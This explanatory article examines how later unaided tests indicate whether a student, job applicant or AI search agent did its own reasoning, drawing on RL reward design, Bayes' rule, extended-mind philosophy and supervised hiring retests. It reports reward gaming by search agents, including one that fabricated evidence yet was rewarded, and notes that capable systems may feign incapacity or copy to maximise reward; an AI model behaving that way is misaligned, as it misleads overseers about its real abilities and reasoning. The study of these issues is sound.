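# Later unaided performance as evidence that an agent did its own thinking

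## What a later unaided test is meant to show

A later unaided test is meant to show whether a person or an AI system did the thinking behind an earlier success. An examiner removes the help that was available the first time, sets the same task or a related one, and infers from the new performance how the earlier success came about. Teachers use such tests with students, employers with job applicants, and AI researchers with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

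*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two versions of a search agent, a language model that can query a search engine before it answers. One version searched and answered from the results. The other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. They were equally accurate, but Verma expects only the version that searches to keep doing well on questions about anything the model did not memorise in training.

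When one agent answers a question by searching and another answers from memory, it is not obvious which did its own thinking. Self-performed cognition means that the agent credited with a result carried out the reasoning that produced it. An outsourced success is a correct result whose decisive reasoning came from a tool, a document, another person or another model. The searching agent had an outsourced success if a retrieved page stated the answer. If it had to work out what to look for and then combine facts from different pages, it did much of the reasoning itself. The agent that answered from memory had no help at the time, but repeating a sentence from its training data is hardly reasoning. Researchers call a model contaminated when test questions or their answers were available to it, in training or through search, and such a model can appear to reason unaided when it is only repeating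 an answer.

### Why the score cannot separate them

Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually an outcome-based reward, one that depends only on the final result and not on how the agent reached it. The standard version for search agents, as *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) sets it out, has two inputs, the agent's final answer *a* and the set *A* of accepted answers:

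*R(a, A) = 1 if a matches an answer in A, ignoring capitals and punctuation; otherwise 0.*

The reward does not depend on the searches, the pages or the reasoning, so two agents that give the same answer get the same reward. A school mark given only for the correct final answer works the same way.

Training that rewards only correct answers has the same gap. In one common scheme, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group (plus a small constant). If every attempt is correct, every credit is zero, so training doesn't favour one route to the answer over another. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone gives equal credit to an answer from memory, an answer drawn from retrieved evidence, and an answer recalled after a needless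 search. *SOAR* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent called Search-R1 failed to find the key evidence for a question, made some up, and still gave the right answer. In training, an attempt like that can receive a positive reward, which may strengthen the habit.

A correct answer is better evidence of how an agent reached it when few other methods would have produced it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely gave correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right number. When models had to pick the better of two replies, where guessing succeeds half the time, they often picked correctly but gave flawed reasons. Hard search questions are like the mathematics problems because they are difficult to answer correctly without the key evidence. *Diagnosing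 Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions for which some retrieved that evidence and others did not. Agents with the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those without it. A correct answer to such a question is therefore already strong evidence that the agent found the document.

That helps with lucky guesses and much less with authorship. A valid proof can be somebody else's proof.

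### When the agent's own reasoning matters

Often it does not matter whether an agent looked up an answer or already knew it. A traveller who wants a train time is better off with a looked-up answer than a remembered one. Designers of search agents disagree about which habit to encourage. Verma adds reward when the retrieved text supports the answer. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) penalizes correct answers that relied on search, so that the model tries its own knowledge first. Cheng and colleagues give extra reward for answering directly when the model can manage without searching, and for making real use of the evidence when it cannot.

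The agent's own reasoning starts to matter when the agent will later have to work without help. Students are the familiar example. The *Digital Education Outlook* (OECD, 2026) reports that students with general-purpose AI tools produce better work than their peers, but that in several studies this advantage disappeared or even reversed in exams without the tools. The OECD wants schools to build independent thinking and foundational skills before they introduce general-purpose AI. In its survey, 72% of lower secondary teachers believe that AI can harm academic integrity by letting students pass off work as their own.

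For an AI system, the equivalent case is a question that no source answers, such as a fault that no engineer has seen or a dispute that no court has decided. People may want to rely on the system's judgement in just these cases, and a long record of right answers all copied from documents would be little evidence of how well it will do.

### Grading the steps instead of the answer

One older remedy is to grade the working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison on a language task, using grade-school word problems. It compared feedback on the final result (outcome-based) with feedback on each step of the reasoning (process-based). A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got nearly as many wrong, 22.3%.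 When people checked the steps in solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. The checkers disagreed a good deal. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both had to object and rises to 31.7% if one objection was enough, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

Four years later, both kinds of feedback are in use. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). Models that score individual steps have become important for checking solutions, searching among candidates and training, but reliable step labels remain the bottleneck (Deng, Liu and colleagues, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, 2026). The scorer is itself a trained model, and according to *VeriGate*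 (2026) it can be biased and open to gaming. Hand-written rewards for good behaviour carry a similar risk. When Verma trained a search agent on the sum of correctness and four behavioural terms, the training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's fix was to count the behavioural terms only to the extent that the answer was correct.

Step-by-step grading also works poorly for some tasks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the fault in an agent task may be an action the agent never took or evidence it never gathered. In those cases, there is no clearly wrong step to mark. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models to better reasoning without written steps, so a grader who relies on written steps can assess less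 of the thinking.

Process feedback doesn't show who did the thinking, because it grades only the steps on the page, and a student who copies out a friend's complete solution hands in faultless steps. A record of how the work was done would be better evidence. Verma logs every query an agent sends and every document it retrieves, and such a log would show which of the two equally accurate agents had searched. But nobody keeps a log of how a student works at home. When the record is missing or incomplete, the remaining option is a later unaided test.

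### Three ways to test again

Suppose a student doing homework with a phone on the desk correctly answers this problem: in how many ways can six people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit side by side? The answer is 72, counting rotations as the same seating. The neat way to get it is to treat the pair as a single person, count the seatings in which they sit together (48), and subtract those from the total (120). The student could have worked this out or looked it up on the phone.

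Access removal, which AI researchers also call ablation, means repeating the task or a similar one with a tool, search or guidance taken away. For example, the teacher sets the seating problem again in class, without phones. Doing this over a set of problems gives an aided score and an unaided score, and the gain is the aided score minus the unaided score. A student who gets 90% of the problems right with a phone and 60% without one has a gain of 30 percentage points.

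A student who repeats the identical problem may simply remember that the answer is 72. A held-out variant is a new version that needs the same skill but that nobody could have copied or memorised beforehand. For example, with eight people at the table, the answer becomes 3,600.

A student could still pass by memorising the formula for round tables. A transfer test therefore sets a different kind of task to see whether the skill carries over. The teacher might ask for the chance that the two red aces lie next to each other in a shuffled pack of cards. Treating the pair as one object solves this too (the chance is 1 in 26), but the wording doesn't suggest that method. Failure here is harder to interpret than failure on the variant, because a student can understand the seating problem and not see that the card problem can be solved the same way.

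The same procedures work on language models, where removing access often means switching off search. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used this test to choose a model that would write final answers from evidence collected by a separate search agent. Two candidates answered 3,869 questions without retrieval, so any right answer had to come from memory. A DeepSeek model answered 36.65% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers took the higher score as a sign of contamination and chose Qwen, because a model that already knows the answers would hide whether the search agent had done its job.

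The educational model for these tests is the closed-book exam, in which students answer without notes, search or tools. AI researchers use the same term for an answer that a language model produces using only its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Classroom exams usually combine access removal with held-out variants, since a teacher who takes away the notes will normally change the questions too. Unlike the AI version, they also have an invigilator and are announced in advance. Students who expect an exam prepare for it, so researchers studying closed-book exams have to account for the advance notice.

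### Having a skill and having used it

A later test measures a skill the agent has when it takes the test, but the question is whether the agent did the reasoning earlier. An agent may have done that reasoning and still fail the test, or pass it without having done the reasoning.

Suppose the student with the seating problem had a chatbot solve it on Monday and copied the solution. On Tuesday the student read it over, saw why the pair counts as one person, and practised on three more problems. On Friday the student passes every test the teacher can devise. The student now has an internalised skill, meaning one that a person or system can exercise without the help, however they came by it, but Monday's homework was still an outsourced success. Now suppose a classmate worked the problem out alone on Monday. By the summer exam the classmate has forgotten the trick and fails, but Monday's reasoning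 was still the classmate's own.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the examiner wants to know. An employer who needs someone to do seating plans from Friday onwards can ignore how Monday's work was done, but that matters to a teacher deciding whether the homework was honest and to a developer who wants to know which habit a reward has been strengthening.

Researchers can freeze a copy of an AI model and run it again with search switched off, so that it neither learns nor forgets between the two runs. But a model that can answer without search may still have relied on it when it was available. Cheng and colleagues therefore run two tests. They first ask the frozen model the question closed-book, which shows whether it *could* have answered alone. Then they return to the attempt in which it searched, delete only the retrieved passages just before the final answer, and check whether the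 answer changes. This second test comes much closer to showing what the answer depended on at the time. However, the model's earlier reasoning stays in place, so an answer it had already copied from a passage into its notes could survive the deletion.

A teacher cannot go back to Monday evening and check whether a student would have reached the answer without a phone. The teacher has only Friday's result, and has to ask how many times more probable a pass is from a student who did the homework than from one who copied it. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If most of the students who copied on Monday have learned the method by Friday, the ratio will be close to one, and a pass will be almost no evidence that a student did the homework.

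## What a pass or a failure can imply about earlier work

Suppose 100 students hand in a correct answer to the seating problem. Half of them worked it out and half copied it from a phone, and the teacher doesn't know who did which. On Friday they all take an unaided test. Of the students who did the work, 80% pass, compared with 40% of the copiers. That makes 60 passes, 40 of them by students who did the work, so a student who passes has a 67% chance of having done it. Of the 40 students who fail, 10 did the work, so the chance for a student who fails is 25%.

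Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures. In its odds form it is:

*odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that the student did the work divided by the probability that the student did not, so here they start at 1. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 80/40, or 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 1 (a 67% probability that the student did the work). The ratio for a failure is 20/60, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 3 (25%).

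Suppose the copiers study the solution before Friday and 70% of them pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass drops to 80/70, about 1.14, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 53%. The questions are the same, and 80% of the students who did the work still pass. The test has lost most of its value as evidence about what students did on Monday because the copiers have since learned something.

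What a pass or a failure implies also depends on how many students copied. If 90 of the 100 students did their own homework and the original pass rates hold, 18 of those 90 will fail, along with 6 of the 10 copiers. A teacher who accused everyone who failed would be wrong about 18 of those 24 students.

A pass is more informative when the test is hard. Suppose 30% of students who did the work pass, but only 3% of those who copied. If a student is equally likely to have done the work or copied, a pass raises the probability that they did the work to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 42%, because most students fail anyway. A failure is more informative when the test is easy. If 99% of students who did the work pass and 70% of copiers do, a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 59%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

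All of these calculations need two pass rates, which the teacher can't get from the Friday results alone. Somebody has to test students whose history is already known, for example from watching some of them solve the problem. Employers who retest job applicants under supervision need the same two rates.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a pass by a student who copied the earlier work, and a false failure is a failure by a student who did the work themselves. Both have several possible causes, and different controls help with different causes.

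| Result | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | The student could already solve such problems | A pretest before the homework |
| False pass | The student learned the method from the copied solution | A delay, if that learning fades |
| False pass | The student picked up the method from lessons or practice during the week | An untreated comparison group, which never had the homework |
| False pass | The student remembered the question and its answer | Fresh items |
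| Either | A lucky guess or a careless slip | More questions |
| False failure | The student forgot the method | A shorter delay |
| False failure | The student didn't recognise the problem in a new format | New numbers in the old format |
| False failure | The student lacked a smaller skill that the phone had supplied | A separate test of that skill |
| False failure | The student didn't try | A reason to try, such as a grade |

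A pretest identifies the students for whom Friday's test is nearly useless as evidence, since anyone who could already solve the problem will probably pass whether or not they copied the homework. A pretest can also teach, because a class that has struggled with a seating problem on Monday morning may pay more attention to the next one. A student who fails the pretest and passes on Friday has learned something in between, though not necessarily by doing the homework.

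The comparison group shows how much students would have learned anyway. If 35% of students who never saw the homework pass on Friday, then most of the copiers' 40% pass rate probably has nothing to do with the homework. The teacher can use this comparison to correct the average, but can't tell from it whether a particular student learned the method in Wednesday's lesson.

If the unaided test is delayed, copiers may forget what they read, but other students forget too, and everyone has longer to practise. The delay therefore helps to distinguish copiers from the others only if reading a solution leaves a weaker memory than working one out. That isn't safe to assume, because a well-explained answer can teach well.

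Fresh items, or held-out variants, can introduce new difficulties. With eight people at the table, the student has to work out 5,040 − 1,440 and the products behind those numbers. Taking away the phone removes the calculator along with the solution, so a student who used the phone on Monday only as a calculator may understand exactly why the pair counts as one person and still get the multiplication wrong.

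Lack of effort is harder to detect. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system will do in given circumstances, from a capacity, which it may have without using. Someone who perfectly feigns stupidity still has the capacity to answer sensibly. A machine might be intelligent but programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. A failed test shows only that the agent did not perform, so the examiner needs some other reason to think that it could not.

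Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of luck but not of most of the other causes. Suppose that by Friday 90% of the students who did the work have the skill, and so do 60% of the copiers. If everyone with the skill passes the test and everyone without it fails, a pass gives a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, in favor of the student having done the work. More questions can't raise that ratio, because the test already measures the skill perfectly and many of the copiers have it.

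### Histories that end in the same place

Homework done on Monday can affect a test on Friday only through what it leaves behind, such as a skill, a memory or a page of notes. If one student reasons through the homework, another copies it and then studies, and both reach Friday in exactly the same state, no test given that day can show which of them copied.

Mathematicians describe this kind of dependence as a Markov process. In such a process, as *Monogamy of Temporal Correlations* (2019) explains, the present state is as useful for predicting the future as the full history. Here the chain has three links:

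*how the homework was done → the student's state on Friday → the test result*

A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to every chain of this form. It implies that the test result cannot contain more information about the homework than the student's state does. *Quantum information theory* states that "once information has been lost, it is gone forever." The state contains complete information about the homework only if someone who knew everything about that state could reconstruct how the student did it.

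Information theorists use bits to measure how much information a test result provides about whether a student did the homework. If the student is equally likely to have done it or copied it, finding out for certain provides one bit. If 80% of the students who did the work and 40% of the copiers pass, the test result provides about 0.12 bits on average. If the copiers study and 70% of them pass, it provides about 0.01 bits.

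Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem, since they infer ancient events from living organisms. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) sets out a second theorem, under which the information that the present contains about the past shrinks exponentially towards zero as time passes. The theorem applies if the chances of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the process doesn't run in a fixed cycle.

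A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose everyone who did the homework starts with the skill and no copier does. Each week, 30% of the students without the skill learn it and 10% of those with it forget it. After one week, 90% of the students who did the homework have the skill, compared with 30% of the copiers, so a pass on a perfect test has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of having done the homework. After five weeks, the figures are about 77% and 69%, and the ratio is 1.1. Real learning and forgetting rates are not constant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a real class, but the example shows that knowing who has the skill can become nearly useless for telling who did the homework.

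A test can reveal more about older events than about recent ones. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which only compares events along a single chain. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* describes cases in which living organisms provide more information about an ancient ancestor than about a more recent one. Similarly, Friday's test could be better evidence that a student learned to multiply years ago than that the student did Monday's homework.

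A later test can do somewhat better by checking more than skill. Someone who solved the problem may remember a false start, which someone who copied would not have. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* connects its results to a similar principle from Darwin, that similarities useful to two species are poor evidence of common ancestry. Natural selection could have produced a useful feature in each species separately, but a shared useless or harmful feature is harder to explain that way. A correct answer is like the useful feature, since every sound method leads to it. Questions about dead ends and odd choices of notation may therefore reveal more than another seating problem, at least until copiers learn to prepare for them.

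### Frozen models and models still in training

An AI model can be an extreme case. Suppose a model with frozen parameters and no memory between sessions answered a question correctly on Monday with search switched on. It keeps nothing from that attempt, so a rerun on Friday can't detect any trace of Monday's reasoning.

The rerun is still informative because the same parameters produced both attempts. If the model fails the question in all 50 closed-book reruns, it almost certainly needed something from the search results on Monday. If it succeeds in 48 of the 50, it could have answered alone on Monday but may still have copied the answer from a web page. Reruns show only what the model could have done, so Cheng and colleagues also alter the original attempt to test what it did.

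A frozen model can't learn, practise or forget between tests, but it may still pass because it memorised the question in training or got lucky, or fail because the format is new. An agent that saves notes or files between sessions is more like the student, so whoever tests it has to delete those files or take them into account.

A model still in training carries traces of its earlier attempts, because training adjusts its parameters according to the rewards those attempts earned. Its developer can save a copy before each round of training and test that copy at any time. This provides a pretest that teaches the model nothing, which a teacher cannot give a student. But each adjustment combines the effects of many attempts, so a higher unaided score afterwards is evidence about the batch but very little evidence about any particular attempt.

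A higher score also doesn't show that the rewarded attempts contained good reasoning. If a model is rewarded for an attempt in which it copied an answer from a page, it may become more likely to give that answer without the page. Developers sometimes intend this, and train models with help that they later withdraw. The model can then internalise a skill even though its early successes relied on that help.

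### When the later test earns the reward

A teacher who worries about copying might make Friday's test count towards the grade. This gives students a reason to try, but it also gives copiers a reason to study. A student who copies on Monday and learns the method by Friday earns the same marks as one who reasoned from the start.

Let *p* be the chance of passing after doing the homework and *q* the chance after copying and studying. Let *V* be the value of a pass to the student. For a student who cares only about marks and effort, doing the homework pays only if:

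*(p − q) × V > extra effort of doing the homework*

Suppose working out the problems takes 60 minutes and gives the student an 80% chance of passing, while copying and studying the solutions takes 25 minutes and gives a 70% chance. Working out the problems then adds 10 percentage points for 35 more minutes of effort, which is worthwhile only if a pass is worth more than 350 minutes, or almost six hours, to the student. The teacher could raise the value of a pass, *V*, by giving the test more weight, but that would also lead copiers to study harder, which raises their pass rate, *q*. If studying closes the gap entirely, no value of *V* is large enough to make working out the problems worthwhile.

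A developer who adds an unaided test to an agent's reward faces the same difficulty. Suppose the agent may keep notes from the searching stage and use them in the later test. It can find a worked solution, write down the method and apply it when search is off, and it gets the same total reward as if it had worked out the method itself. If the developer also subtracts reward for each step, and copying takes fewer steps, copying gets a higher total reward. Even without this penalty, training reinforces whichever approach succeeds more often in early attempts, and for hard problems that is likely to be copying.

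Rewarding performance on the later test discourages copying without learning. But to favour reasoning over copying an answer and studying it, the reward has to depend on something that happens during the original task.

### Whether the process matters

Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, how two agents produce their answers matters even if they would pass all the same tests. Block is arguing against behaviourists about intelligence, who hold that to be intelligent is simply to be able to behave in certain ways.

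Block's main example is an imaginary machine. A large team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. It repeats the search after each of the judge's remarks, so it can reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

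One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. By his own rough estimate, an hour's conversation would need a list of about 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply to a behaviourist, but the size of the list should reassure an examiner. Fresh questions work because no student can memorise an answer to every question a teacher might invent.

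In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and appears brilliant, but he is only passing each grandmaster's moves to the other. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones's play immediately collapses. Removing access to outside help would not expose the conversation machine, because all its answers are stored inside it. Block compares that machine with a two-way radio, which also transmits someone else's intelligence but, unlike the machine, cannot reply by itself. A test without help therefore catches agents that relay answers, but catching agents that have stored them requires new questions.

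Neither comparison fits the student who copied on Monday and understood the method by Friday. Block says that if engineers gave a machine real mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is even though their parents helped develop it. By that standard, the student's skill on Friday is their own. Block's argument is a good reason to care about the process behind a particular performance, but different processes produced Monday's and Friday's answers.

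### When the help is part of the thinker

Removing an agent's access to help assumes that the examiner can tell where the agent ends and the help begins. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that this boundary is not always the skin. In their view, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened inside.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers count this use of the button as part of the player's thinking.

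Clark and Chalmers's best-known case in "The Extended Mind" is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as his counterpart Inga recalls it from memory. They argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Otto would be less competent without the notebook, and they write that the competence of any such system will drop when it loses its external part, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after an operation on her memory, and his lower score doesn't show that somebody else had been doing his thinking.

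The extended mind theory counts only some external aids as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can reach it easily, trusts its contents automatically, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. They would be much less willing to count a guidebook that someone consulted once, and they think the internet usually fails several of the conditions. A student who searches for the seating problem on Monday night and copies a stranger's solution is not using the internet as Otto uses his notebook, so the success is still outsourced.

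Exams produce harder cases. In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler discusses Otis, a student invented by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Otis skips his chemistry classes, smuggles cards copied from the textbook into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, he replies that the cards are part of his mind. The tutor fails him because he didn't use the abilities that the exam was for. Wheeler thinks the case is less clear. The cards probably aren't part of Otis's mind, because he has no long history of relying on them, but with such a history he might have grounds for an appeal.

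Even so, the tutor has the stronger argument about testing. An exam can measure what a student can do without cards even if the cards are part of the student's mind, just as a swimming test can measure what someone can do without flippers.

Another reason to interpret low unaided scores with care is that someone who does poorly without their notes may have seen no need to memorise what was in them. Wheeler describes an experiment in which Betsy Sparrow and colleagues asked people to type 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half believed it would delete them. Those who expected deletion later remembered more, while an explicit instruction to remember made no significant difference.

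Help can also be essential without doing any of the reasoning. In Krist Vaesen's example, an airport baggage inspector called Sissi uses a scanner that occasionally shows false images of weapons to keep her alert. One day she spots a real gun that she would probably have missed on an older machine. Vaesen concludes that she knows there is a gun in the bag but that the credit belongs to the technology or to whoever installed it. Wheeler replies that if the scanner is part of her extended mind, the credit is hers. Sissi would probably fail a later test without the new scanner, even though she was the one who looked at the picture and recognised the gun. A failure after the help is removed therefore shows at most that the agent needed it, not that it did the decisive thinking.

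Many of the replies to Clark and Chalmers come from virtue epistemologists, philosophers who explain knowledge as success that comes from a person's own abilities. One of them, Ernest Sosa, defines a competence as a disposition whose basis lies in the agent. That seems to exclude notebooks, but virtue epistemologists disagree about whether it has to. Kelp (2011) argues that extended cognition creates no new problem for such theories. Wheeler proposes that a resource belongs to a person when it is properly integrated with the rest of their thinking, and that merely owning it is not enough. Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory, bought slaves, had them trained to memorise poetry, and believed that he therefore knew whatever they knew.

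In *Extended virtue epistemology* (2018), Duncan Pritchard takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that an ability such as remembering can extend into a phone if the person uses it as fluently as their own memory. But he argues that intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, cannot, because having one involves reflecting on how one thinks and caring about the truth. His example is a device that prompts its owner to reconsider hasty judgements. It may extend an ability if the owner comes to rely on it without thinking, but once the owner uses it deliberately, having judged that it helps them find the truth, it is a tool and the virtue belongs to the owner. Pritchard worries about a child who has instant access to a huge store of facts and never questions any of them.

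In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard thinks a school should ideally test students without technology if it wants to improve what they can do with their own brains. If it wants them to become good at thinking with technology, an exam that includes the technology may be the better test. He imagines students who first learn what addition and multiplication are and then use calculators for long sums. An exam without calculators would test whether they can do long sums unaided, which their teachers had chosen not to teach.

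An examiner has to decide who or what is being credited before deciding which aids to remove. Otto should keep his notebook in a test of whether he can find his way around New York, but not in a test of his memory. If a company sells a language model together with a search engine, the model's closed-book score measures only one component of the product. That score becomes important if the company claims that the model itself can reason through a problem when a search would find nothing useful.

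## Supervised retests in hiring

Many employers let job applicants take ability tests online at home, with nobody watching, because this is cheap and applicants can live anywhere. Some employers then retest the highest scorers under supervision. If a candidate does much worse the second time, the employer suspects that the candidate had help with the first test.

The US military uses a system of this kind for recruits. According to ASVAB's *PiCAT*, applicants take a two- to three-hour entrance test at home, without help or a calculator. Those whose scores may qualify them take a supervised test of 25 to 30 minutes within 45 days. They get no score for this second test, which the military uses only to check whether the two performances are consistent. If they are, the home score becomes official.

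*Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications* (Aguado, Vidal and colleagues, 2018) cites a global survey in which only 18.3% of respondents used a supervised retest as a security measure. Of the companies that tested by computer, 40% used only unsupervised tests.

### Measuring the drop

The two tests contain different questions, so an employer can't simply compare the percentages of correct answers. Test designers instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates on the same scale. Zero is usually about average, and most people are between −2 and 2. In one common model, the chance that a candidate of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is:

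*c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. On a multiple-choice question with *b* = 0, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, a candidate with an ability of 0.3 has a 68% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1.8 has an 89% chance.

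A computer estimates a candidate's ability from their answers and calculates a standard error, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from their true ability. If the estimate is 1.8 and the standard error is 0.2, the candidate's ability is probably between 1.4 and 2.2. Many hiring tests are adaptive, meaning the computer chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far. An adaptive test needs fewer questions to give a precise estimate, but a very short one still has a large standard error.

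Guo and Drasgow (2010) proposed a widely used statistic for comparing the two estimates:

*Z = (unsupervised estimate − supervised estimate) / √(unsupervised error² + supervised error²)*

If a candidate's ability was the same on both occasions, *Z* should exceed 2.32 only about 1% of the time. An employer can flag candidates whose *Z* is above this cutoff. The comparison is one-sided, so it never flags a candidate who does better under supervision.

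Suppose a candidate's home estimate is 1.8, with an error of 0.2, and the supervised estimate is 0.3, with an error of 0.5. *Z* is about 2.8, and the employer flags the candidate. If the supervised estimate is 0.8 instead, *Z* is about 1.9 and the employer does not flag the candidate, even though the estimate has fallen by one point. With these errors, only a drop of at least 1.25 points leads to a flag. A longer supervised test would be more sensitive. If its error were also 0.2, the same one-point drop would give a *Z* of about 3.5.

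### How often a flag is right

The 1% false-alarm rate comes from a theory that is less accurate for short tests. Checking the rate requires candidates known to be honest, so Aguado and colleagues simulated them. They copied a real adaptive test of English grammar, with 30 questions at home and 10 under supervision. Simulated honest candidates had the same ability on both tests, while simulated cheats had an ability one to four points higher on the home test.

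The researchers had to adjust the formula first. A weak candidate who cheated at home begins the retest with questions that are far too hard, and the standard error can become so large that even a huge drop looks like chance. Guo and Drasgow's original statistic caught only 30% of the cheats who raised their ability from −2 to 2. When Aguado and colleagues capped the standard error at 1, they caught 89% of them. With the cap, they flagged these shares of each group:

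| Real ability | Honest | Raised by 1 | Raised by 2 | Raised by 3 | Raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9% | 18.5% | 41.9% | 71.2% | 89.3% |
| −1 | 2.9% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 87.8% | |
| 0 | 0.2% | 53.6% | 85.4% | | |
| 1 | 0.7% | 59.8% | | | |
| 2 | 1.4% | | | | |

The retest is least likely to catch weak candidates who cheat a little, but few of them would score well enough at home to be retested. A looser cutoff, which in theory should flag 5% of honest candidates, raised almost all the detection rates to between 75% and 100%, but it flagged 16% of honest candidates at the lower end of the ability range.

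Aguado and colleagues do not calculate how likely a flagged candidate is to have cheated, but this can be worked out from their rates using Bayes' rule. Suppose 1,000 candidates all performed at an ability of 2 at home, but only 900 have that ability, while the other 100 have an ability of 1 and had help. The retest flags about 13 of the honest candidates and 60 of the cheats, so a flagged candidate has about an 83% chance of having cheated. Of the roughly 930 candidates who are not flagged, about 40 cheated, or 4%.

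The 83% depends heavily on the assumption that one candidate in ten cheats. If only 20 of the 1,000 cheated, a flagged candidate would have a 47% chance of having cheated.

### Other statistics

Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, compared the capped *Z* with four alternatives, using simulated candidates for an English listening test. One alternative, a likelihood ratio test, begins by finding the single ability that best fits all of a candidate's answers. It then fits a separate ability to each of the two tests. If two abilities make the answers much more probable than one does, the candidate probably didn't perform at the same level both times. (This ratio compares one ability with two, so it is not the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which compares cheats with honest candidates.)

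Sanz and colleagues recommend a modified version with a correction for small numbers of questions. On average, it caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cheats than *Z*, and its false-alarm rate was 1.4%, compared with 1.2% for *Z*. Another option, the score test, caught about as many cheats but flagged 2.1% of honest candidates, about twice the intended rate.

The difference between the two English tests is much larger. When candidates with an ability of 1 performed on the listening test at home as if their ability were 2, *Z* flagged 20% of them and the recommended statistic flagged 27%. On the grammar test, *Z* flagged 60%. The listening test's bank has 95 questions, compared with 197 for grammar, and no listening question has a difficulty above 1.16, so ten leftover questions provide little information about a strong candidate. If one candidate in ten cheats, as before, a candidate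 flagged by *Z* on the listening test would have a 74% chance of having cheated, and an unflagged candidate would still have an 8% chance.

An employer can also save time by stopping the retest as soon as the evidence is clear either way. In simulations by Makransky and Glas (*Unproctored Internet test verification*, 2011), this kind of retest was just over a quarter as long as a fixed-length one and caught cheats just as well.

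### 954 real candidates

Aguado and colleagues then applied the capped *Z* to job candidates at a Spanish company in 2012 and 2013. Of the 3,486 people who took the grammar test at home, 954 did well enough to take the supervised one. The researchers flagged 132 of them, or 13.84%. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about ten flags.

The flagged candidates' average estimate fell from 1.81 at home to −0.24 under supervision, while the other candidates' average barely changed, from 1.21 to 1.16. Each flagged candidate then answered 20 more supervised questions. Their average rose to 0.32, so the first ten questions had exaggerated the drop, but the longer test cleared only five of the 132. This result confirms the flags less strongly than it seems to, because the longer test included the ten answers that had led to each flag.

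The researchers also measured how long candidates took to answer, which is not used to calculate *Z*. Flagged candidates spent 5.78 seconds longer on each supervised question than predicted from their home scores and the questions' difficulty. When the researchers replaced the home scores with the estimate from the longer supervised test, the unexplained difference shrank to 0.64 seconds and was no longer statistically significant.

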